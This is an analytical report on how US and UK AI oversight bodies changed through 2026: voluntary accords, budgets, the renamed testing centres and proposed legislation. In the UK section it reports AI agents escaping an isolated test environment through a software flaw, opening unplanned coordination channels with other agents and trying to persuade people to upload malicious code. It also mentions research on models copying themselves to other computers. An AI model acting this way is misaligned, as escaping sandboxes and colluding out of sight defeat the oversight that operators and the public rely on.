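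Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days began that day, they end in mid-February 2027.

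Until December the Accord had no dates, and the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to hold a board meeting to review its compliance by that date, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

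| Commitment | Date | Legal form | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge to the White House | 21 July 2023 | Voluntary promise | Publicity only | Open-ended, unevenly kept |
| Biden's order | 30 October 2023 | Executive order using a 1950 statute | Legal duty to report | Ended when Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Declaration between states | None | On paper, with no duties attached |
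| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024 | Voluntary agreements | None | Renegotiated, with similar deals for three more companies |
| Trump's order | 2 June 2026 | Executive order directed at agencies | No duty on developers to submit models | In force |
| Testing framework | By 1 August 2026 | Voluntary scheme | Informal pressure | No public text as of 10 September |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary promise | Publicity and informal pressure | First deadlines ahead |
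| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Presidential task force | No power of its own over companies | Preparing its advice |
| Teams, auditors and timetables | Due 31 December 2026 | Voluntary promise | As for the Accord | Pending |
| Minimum internal standards | Due 31 January 2027 | Voluntary promise | As for the Accord | Pending |

### Did speed cost legal force?

Neither round of commitments produced an act of Congress, for different reasons each time. In 2023 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and Congress passed no general AI law, so Biden used existing presidential powers. In 2026 Trump's party controlled both chambers, but he did not want binding rules and had ruled out mandatory licences a month before the break-in. A slower process seems unlikely to have achieved more in either year. The one delay on record, between the cancelled ceremony in May and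 the signing in June, left the government with a shorter review period.

The fast measures with force relied on laws that Congress had passed long before. Biden used the Defense Production Act, and Trump's Commerce Department used its control over exports. This suggests that a measure can be both fast and forceful when the authority already exists, but a president can drop such a measure as easily as adopt it, as happened with Biden's reporting rule. Building new authority takes longer. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and it was proposed two years before the extinction statement.

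Weak legal form may also explain some of the speed. Seven companies signed in July 2023 because the pledge did not require them to change much. Had Biden offered a binding version, they would have brought in lawyers, and the negotiation might have outlasted public interest. The table contains some evidence for two opposing views of such pledges. Someone who wants strong rules could object that an easy promise lets politicians claim the problem is under control. Someone who prefers a modest start could point to the testing agreements, which began as a voluntary arrangement between a new office and two companies and now cover five.

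The 2026 promises are more specific than the 2023 ones, with dates and a named set of tasks. They may also be slightly easier to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He probably would not use that power against a company that had just signed a pact with the president.

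### An incident is a different kind of alarm

The extinction statement led to the company pledge in 52 days. The Accord came two to three months after the break-in, depending on which date in July one counts from. By this crude measure, a real incident produced a commitment no faster than a one-sentence warning did. But the political conditions were very different. Biden's officials were already talking to the companies when the statement came out, whereas Trump had scrapped those officials' main achievement and resisted new rules.

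The Trump administration's requests changed after July. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the June order as "squarely focused" on cyber defence, spies and criminals, and not on wider safety. After the break-in, the Accord's signatories agreed to keep their own models from hacking into other people's systems. In October the Force commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers, and gave "model control and accountability" the same prominence as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The incidents very probably caused this change, because the new wording describes what had just happened.

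It is also a partial exception to the prediction, drawn from securitization theory, that governments preoccupied with rivals will keep working on misuse and lose interest in loss of control. A government preoccupied with China did act on a form of loss of control, but it gave the task to the companies, and the Accord gave no new powers to the centre that tests models for the government.

None of the American measures in 2026 rested on a warning of extinction. Trump presented the Super Intelligence Force as a way to keep America ahead, and the Accord reads like controls for a bank or a factory. The administration described a break-in as something close to a product fault, when it could also have called it a crime or an early sign of catastrophe. The 2026 commitments are therefore evidence of the effect of events at least as much as of framing.

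The earlier warnings could still have mattered indirectly. The 2023 pledge, which four of the six companies signed that July and Nvidia joined in September, already included testing before release and outside evaluators. When something went wrong, the companies had already agreed to these remedies, perhaps under the influence of the extinction debate. This fits Downs's view that programmes created while the public is alarmed usually outlive the alarm. But the same ideas are standard in aviation and finance, and officials could have borrowed them from there.

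Any of several other pressures in the autumn of 2026 might have led the president to want a signing ceremony with the heads of the companies. Congress was asking questions, midterm elections were weeks away, and on the day of the signing the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

A company can meet the December deadline for auditors just by signing a contract. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges don't set a date by which the auditors must finish. All six companies could therefore meet their December deadlines without anyone outside them knowing in January whether the controls work.

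## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute?

The testing agreements that outlasted Biden's order belong to a small office inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. Its staff still test models, but they have no permanent director and publish less of what they find. Trump's officials acted for different reasons in 2025 and 2026, and they hardly mentioned extinction in either year.

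### Three names and two mandates

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its testing programme as an imitation of the safety institutes abroad. In 2024, under its director Elizabeth Kelly, the institute drafted guidance on managing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that can also be used for harm. SIIA, a software trade association with nearly 400 members, responded to the institute's call for comments with *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). An early project under Biden therefore already dealt with people who misuse AI, a danger that Trump's officials kept on their list of AI dangers.

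In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it new duties. The renamed centre became industry's main government contact for testing. Its staff were to look for "demonstrable risks", compare American models with those of adversaries, and search foreign systems for backdoors. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for a larger budget for the centre, describes this as a shift towards national security and foreign developments.

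By March 2026, according to a presentation by NIST (2026), the centre had five areas of focus, none of which contained the word "safety". Two were about getting people at home and abroad to adopt American AI, one about tracking competition with China, and two about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

The second renaming did not change the mandate. The text NIST now publishes opens with the sentence MacKenzie quoted from the department's 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

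The institute's work has changed less than its name. Before Lutnick's announcement, it won a federal loan to evaluate models' dual-use capabilities and develop ways of managing their risks. IFP counts that loan in the renamed centre's budget because the tasks match. Since the latest change of name, NIST has also issued the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so the centre is working on at least one form of loss of control, although its mandate omits the subject.

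### What Lutnick objected to

Announcing the 2025 change, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation while ensuring that commercial systems met national security standards.

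Lutnick attacked regulation and censorship. He did not mention extinction or runaway AI, or accuse anyone of exaggerating the danger, although Vance's speech in Paris four months earlier had made that an easy accusation. With the word "guise", he accused the previous administration of using security as a pretext for ordinary rules, which is close to what Wæver feared politicians would do. But Lutnick kept security as a reason for the centre's work, so his objection was to who had invoked it and for what purpose.

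Lutnick's accusation is a poor fit for the institute, which had no power to regulate or censor anybody. Trump had also already revoked Biden's reporting rule for developers. Lutnick was probably condemning Biden's policy as a whole, and the institute was the part of it he controlled.

The word "demonstrable" in the list of duties is the best textual evidence that officials also wanted to exclude existential concerns, but it is weak evidence. Nobody can demonstrate an extinction in advance, yet Ted Lieu, a Democrat who signed the 2023 extinction statement, used the same word in his own bill. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) would have the centre support research on safety risks "across several timescales", including demonstrable ones. Lieu's wording does leave room for other risks, though, while the administration's "focus" leaves little.

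### Ten, eleven or fifteen million dollars

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they count different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The sum Congress set aside for fiscal 2026, the year to September 2026 |
| $11 million | The base from which NIST's budget office calculated the 2027 request |
| $15 million | The $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
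| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |

The appropriation was the same in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $15 million figure comes from IFP, which added a year's share of the loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. Because the loan covered only those two years, the centre's funding probably fell by about a third in October 2026. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News gave its budget in November as $10 million again, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Nobody has publicly explained the extra million in NIST's base. NIST may have added it from its general laboratory account, over which its leaders have some discretion.

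*NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), sets out the administration's budget request for 2027. It would raise the centre's funding about two and a half times, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, to speed up American innovation and market dominance, test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analyse Chinese models. (IFP gives the request as $27 million.) The same plan would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by almost 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Only Congress can grant the money, and its committees were still working on the budget in June.

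Even $28 million would fund only a modest institute. IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the centre, assuming that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. A minimal version would cost $26 million and a full one $84 million. The full version would include about $52 million for technical and policy teams, with the rest going to support staff, contracts, computing and overheads. IFP also calculated that the United States would need to spend $850 million to devote the same share of its government budget as Britain does to its institute. That comparison favours Britain, because testing a model costs the same whatever the size of a country's budget.

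### The directors of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only days. The Associated Press wrote that the department hired and then fired him. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Commerce officials, however, told Mitchell that the department preferred someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork.

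The Anthropic explanation is plausible because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". That dispute was about military use, but Anthropic is also one of the companies that warn most often of catastrophe. Some officials may have disliked Burns's background for that reason too, though no account of the dismissal mentions it.

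Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the job instead and resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July, and an official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In April the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" without saying the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became the centre's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in early November.

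### Who may read the results

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials feared that models like Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre could still test models privately and share results with other agencies.

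The order had already sidelined the centre. It assigns the job of building a secret test of hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency, which must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, among others. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that a new group was duplicating the centre's work. Other officials were fighting over AI policy in the same weeks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, found a sympathetic listener in the White House chief of staff and clashed with Cairncross.

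The first public objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. In a letter dated 26 June (Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He released the letter four days later with a statement, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd supported the National Security Agency's part in testing. He argued for openness on the grounds that published evaluations help American researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses away from insecure models. He did not raise extinction or loss of control.

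The pause was only partial. On 17 July the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), nine days after it finished testing the Chinese model. The evaluators judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model released seven months earlier. They also found that its safeguards allowed help with building cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The centre has since published guidance and asked for comments on a draft, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre does seem to have stopped reporting on the leading American models, which were the subject of the fears in June.

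One result did become public, through the company concerned. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models in June, Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell in *SCOOP*. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic may have reported the finding accurately, but if only developers disclose results, the public will hear about the good ones and not the bad ones.

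In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, and it did not name the office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Critics feared that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre attention and money. The evidence for the arrangement is thin, but the report is consistent with what happened in June, when a White House official helped decide what the centre could publish.

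### Bills to write the centre into law

The centre exists because successive commerce secretaries have wanted it to, and members of both parties have proposed to establish it in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill that has advanced furthest, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026. The bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would authorise $20 million a year and rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

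Obernolte thinks the centre needs far more money. At the committee's session he offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. At a hearing in July Obernolte told Kratsios that the eventual figure would be close to $100 million. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources, since the people it needs can earn much more at private companies. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack that week, and Obernolte called it a "loss of control" that showed how urgent the centre's mission was. Obernolte, a Republican, was defending the centre in the safety movement's language, but he was using it to describe something that had just happened.

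Lieu's bill, drafted in April, is more modest. It would authorise $10 million for 2027 alone, keep the centre's 2025 name, and put the director of NIST, or someone the director picks, in charge.

Neither bill is known to have gone further than the committee vote in June. Either would have to be reintroduced if it did not pass both the House and the Senate before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte's bill would expire five years after enactment and Lieu's after six, and both deny the centre any regulatory power.

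Neither bill would have prevented the troubles of 2026. Under Obernolte's bill, the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, with no fixed term, and publishing evaluations would be optional. Information from companies would stay secret unless they agreed to release it. The bill would entitle the director to a place in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Lieu's bill would let staff report breaches of scientific integrity confidentially, which might deter an official from rewriting a finding.

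Outside Congress, 26 organisations wrote to House budget leaders in April asking for more money for NIST and the centre. They included universities, the software trade association that had commented on the 2024 guidance, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they justified the request on the grounds of American competitiveness and public trust. Even people who believe AI could end humanity evidently thought Congress would respond better to a different argument.

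### The centre on the five tests

| Test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existence | Survives in the same agency under its third name |
| Mandate | Partly kept: still tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but loss of control is not on the list and competition with China is |
| Money | Flat at $10 million a year, apart from a loan that has ended |
| Independence | Worse: White House officials have limited what it publishes and, reportedly, asked its staff to report to them |
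| Powers | None at the start and none now |

Independence is hard to score because the institute never had much of it. Its director always answered to the commerce secretary, and developers always decided whether to hand over their models. In 2026, officials began using the control they already had. Mandate is also hard to score, since the technical staff may have spent most of their time on the same tests before and after the summer of 2025.

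### Four possible causes

The institute's association with Biden best explains its renaming in 2025. Trump's officials changed the name within five months of taking office, Lutnick complained about their predecessors, and agencies are generally at greater risk after their founders' party loses power. But the association doesn't explain why the office survived. No statute protected it, so Lutnick could have closed it, yet he kept it and its agreements with developers, and his department signed more of them in 2026. The association also doesn't explain why the administration sidelined the centre after remaking and staffing it itself.

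General cuts to NIST explain less of what happened to the centre than one might expect, because the administration asked for a large increase for the centre in the same budget that cut NIST's laboratories. The centre has still lost staff, and it draws on those laboratories. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) partly blames the "gutting of agencies" for weakening the government's oversight of AI.

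Industry pressure probably shaped what the centre may do. Its duties include defending American companies against foreign regulation, and both bills stop regulators from using what companies tell it. But the companies did not want it weak or silent. OpenAI asked the government to strengthen the centre a week before news of the publishing ban, and the Associated Press reports that OpenAI later wanted more money for the centre too. An adequately funded tester with no powers suits a large developer, which can benefit from the tester's approval and loses little if it disapproves. IFP's proposal for a NIST foundation, which could take money from companies and philanthropists to support the centre, would strengthen the centre's ties to industry.

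Existential framing is the hardest of the four to find in the evidence. Neither Lutnick nor anyone involved in the dismissal of Burns or the order to stop publishing cited it. Dislike of the 2023 warnings may have helped make "safety" an unwelcome word, but so may the word's association with Biden, and one case is not enough to separate the two. The events of 2026 also count against the idea of a backlash, because officials restricted the centre just as they became more frightened of AI. They had come to see Mythos as a danger to banks and national security, and they moved the work towards secretive agencies. Securitization theory predicts this when the nation replaces humanity as the thing to protect.

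None of the four causes explains the events of 2026 well. The simplest explanation is that AI testing had become important enough for the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the White House to want control of it, and a small office in a standards agency could not keep them out.

### Why "Super Intelligence" brought no independence

The US testing centre's new name, which refers to superintelligence, came from an executive order that replaced the words "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The new term applies to every kind of AI, including photo-sorting software, so the name doesn't necessarily mean that the government has accepted the warnings of 2023. NIST's general page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last changed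 on 30 September 2026.

Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for something America should win. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence", and retrospectively applies the label to 2025 orders on data centres and exports of American technology. The term is familiar from warnings about extinction, but here the aim is to protect the nation's lead. The centre's duties already reflected that aim under its old name, so nobody had to rethink them.

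The renaming shows how little independence the centre has. A single presidential order on vocabulary renamed a scientific office, and the commerce secretary had done the same by announcement a year earlier. The change did not give the centre a statute, a fixed term for its director or the right to publish. In December the Super Intelligence Force, not the centre, agreed deadlines with the companies.

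## What happened to the UK AI Safety Institute?

The British and American institutes have diverged since both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute has far more money than it started with, and its researchers still study whether AI systems could escape human control. But it is legally vulnerable because no statute protects it or entitles it to access any model. In the autumn of 2026, the White House delayed its access to new American models for 17 days.

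### From growth policy to safety

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers presented its first £100 million mainly as a way to help Britain build and adopt general-purpose models safely, and they talked about national capability and better public services at least as much as danger. The emphasis changed in June, when Sunak appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published a *Financial Times* essay urging governments to slow the race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, and it became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November.

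The government therefore committed the first £100 million more out of economic ambition than fear of extinction. Existential risk framing had more influence on how Hogarth's team spent the money.

Labour took office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, and would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would find harder to direct. By December 2026 the government had done neither.

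### What Kyle dropped

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the dangers as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Besides the criminal misuse team, it announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, and in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The wording shifted between the announcement, the letter and the statement.

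| Document | On bias and free speech | On dangers from AI models themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | Nothing |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | It will not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech" | "we cannot afford to ignore them" |
| Statement to Parliament, 24 February | Its work "doesn't centre on" free speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" | The same words as the letter |

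The statement to Parliament was the mildest, since work that does not "centre on" bias could still include it. Kyle also told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", which is doubtful because Sunak's government had put bias and misinformation in the founding remit.

Freedom of speech had never been in the institute's remit, so Kyle did not narrow its work by ruling it out. He probably did so for American listeners. Vance had complained about ideological bias and censorship in AI at the Paris summit three days before, and he attacked European governments over free speech in Munich on the day Kyle spoke there.

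The institute did lose its work on bias. Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems do what their makers claim, and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The first round of this grant competition offered about £400,000, a tiny fraction of the institute's budget.

Meyer reasonably inferred from the press release that the institute had turned away from runaway AI, but Kyle contradicted this ten days later. He cited a warning in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves", and told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. It is hard to tell whether Kyle had always meant to keep this work or was answering critics of the press release.

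### Did work on loss of control shrink?

The UK AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but it appears to have continued its research on the risk of losing control of AI. The best evidence is a written answer to Parliament in March 2026 by Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister. He confirmed that the institute was researching how AI might become able to evade human control, and how inclined models are to take "misaligned actions", which go against what people intended. It was also supporting the Alignment Project, a consortium that would give researchers up to £27 million to find ways of making AI systems pursue the goals people set for them. The project had started with £15 million in July 2025.

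The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, supports the same conclusion. It describes tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, a skill that a system would need to survive an attempt to shut it down. It also covers research on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, so work on social effects had not stopped altogether either.

These are signs that the institute is doing more work on loss of control, but not necessarily that this work is a larger share of the total. The Alignment Project's partners include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so its £27 million is not all public money, and even the full sum is about a ninth of what the Treasury gave the institute in 2025. Teams working on cyberattacks and weapons may have grown faster. Work on loss of control clearly continued after the change of name, and it very probably grew in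 absolute terms.

### The money

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would receive £240 million. The money came from the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth. The taskforce's first funding had also come with hopes for British industry. Spread evenly over four years, the institute's funding is £60 million a year, or about $80 million, which is consistent with the Associated Press estimate that the American centre gets an eighth as much.

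In October 2026 the government added £120 million for the institute in its annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Officials justified the funding by arguing that Britain would gain AI's economic benefits only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

| Sum | Date | Purpose |
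|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | Initial funding for the taskforce |
| £240 million | June 2025 | The institute |
| £115 million | By September 2026 | Programmes on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents |
| £120 million | October 2026 | A further sum for the institute |
| £100 million | October 2026 | A national AI Biosecurity Lab |

The £115 million is part of a defence investment plan, and its biosecurity part may overlap with the new laboratory, so adding up the whole table would overstate the total. The institute's own two awards since the renaming come to £360 million.

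The British institute counts against the prediction that bodies founded amid alarm shrink as the alarm fades. Kyle's £240 million came in a fairly quiet year, well after Bletchley and before the break-ins of 2026. However, two years is a short time to judge by, and the £120 million doesn't test the prediction because it followed a summer of alarming incidents.

### An incident of its own

One of those incidents was the institute's own. On 7 September, Narayan, by then minister for AI and attending cabinet, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all taken serious actions their operators did not intend. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment, some set up unplanned channels for coordinating with other agents, and some tried to persuade real people to do things for them,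 such as upload malicious code.

Narayan asked MPs to keep the incidents in proportion. All of them happened during testing or development, some after staff had deliberately weakened a model's safeguards. Some of the tasks were impossible as set, and some agents continued to treat their environment as a simulation after reaching the real internet. In the institute's case, staff had deliberately allowed internet access. Narayan thought the precautions recommended by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented every incident. But he added that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards. If ordinary defences did not protect them, much of the responsibility falls on whoever runs the agents, including, in this case, a public body.

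The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It then tightened internet access and began monitoring its tests as they ran. Less than seven weeks later, ministers announced the extra £120 million, although a government that disliked the institute could have used the episode as a reason to shrink it.

### Loss of control enters the cyber bill

On 12 October Narayan announced a wider plan. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised to "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover several AI risks, including loss of control. Officials would also consider how to identify and report near misses, as aviation does, and would work with the cyber centre and the institute to decide how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. They warned that such an incident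 could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

The plan discussed loss of control in connection with actual legislation, which none of the British documents of 2023 had done. But its wording, "explore", commits nobody to act, and the bill is poorly suited to the purpose. As Narayan had described it in September, the bill requires providers of critical services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats. A hospital might therefore have to prepare for a rogue agent while the agent's developer still had no obligations to the institute. Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no legal means of stopping them.

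In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), his speech that day, Narayan compared the institute's "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison fits the institute's expertise better than its power, because Parliament gave the 1833 inspectors a right to enter mills, whereas the institute's experts see a new model only when its developer lets them.

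### An office that ministers can move

When Civil Service World reported the 2025 settlement, the institute was a directorate of the technology department, with no legal existence of its own. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, another Labour prime minister, abolished that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) placed it more specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce set up to drive growth and public sector use of AI.

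A prime minister can move such a body by announcement, without an Act of Parliament, and could close it in much the same way. The move probably raised the institute's standing, and the institute came through the reorganisation better than some other parts of the old department. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that parts of the department still had no home and some staff did not know where they would work, while ministers had confirmed the institute's place. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

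The more serious danger came from abroad. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, apparently following talks between the two governments, since the October plan credited work with developers and with Washington for the tests then under way. The companies broke no British law by complying. Because the institute depends on the goodwill of American companies, it also depends on that of the American government, and a British prime minister's support cannot replace either.

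Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce that dependence by giving the institute more to do besides testing models before release. It could help ministers set requirements for British firms that check AI systems, and expand research on how to verify claims about models. They accept that this would take a political decision to widen its mandate and could overstretch its staff. The institute already has one such asset in Inspect, its free testing software, which other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Under Patashnik's theory, those users would have something to lose if the institute closed, although most live outside Britain and cannot vote there.

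MPs have asked for firmer protection. Onwurah asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in. Later that month, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, another committee chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne's committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, published its own answer on 18 November.

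In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but listed ten gaps around it, including no statutory power to access models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. It warned that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release", or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. Such a duty would give the institute's findings consequences, but Parliament could create it without giving the institute a legal basis.

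### Security as a cover for weak scrutiny

The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, objected to the British institute's shift towards security on the day of the renaming. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was more concerned about military use than about bias. Khlaaf saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain meant to use advanced models in defence, and argued that attackers could exploit such models and extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf feared that officials might scrutinise these systems superficially "under the banner of security" and approve them too early, and called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

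Wæver worried that calling something a security matter would justify too much state action, while Khlaaf worried that it would excuse inadequate checks. Kyle made Khlaaf's worry plausible, because the press release that renamed the institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy and quoted Anthropic's chief executive.

The government defends the institute's cooperation with AI companies on the grounds that it lets officials run scientific tests of new capabilities, as Kyle told Parliament. He also said the institute would examine models from any country, open or closed. Narayan said in a March answer that the work had led OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to fix a large number of vulnerabilities before release. The public has to take most of this on trust. Fixing flaws in private is useful, but it does not show whether the institute would advise against a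 release that a company wanted.

Ties between AI companies and people close to the government's AI work also lend the objection some support. In her September letter, Onwurah questioned why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a senior role at Anthropic while chairing a public research funder that invests in AI. Clifford did not work for the institute, so this complaint is about Whitehall more widely.

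The institute has shown some willingness to publish unwelcome facts, including its own security failure. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), went further in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were unsure how far this would go, but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, with potentially significant harm. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also judged that present safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems.

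Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and published all of it that afternoon. Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), records four principles that Burnham hoped to turn into an agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The principles were that people should be able to control AI at every level, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check developers' safety claims, perhaps from inside the laboratories, and that governments should aim to get the most benefit from the technology. The Prime Minister's Office summed these up as humans always keeping control.

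The letter is good evidence that loss of control was again central to the institute's work. It is weaker evidence of the institute's independence, because Burnham had already decided to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda and the warning helped him. A letter that embarrassed the prime minister would be a better test of independence.

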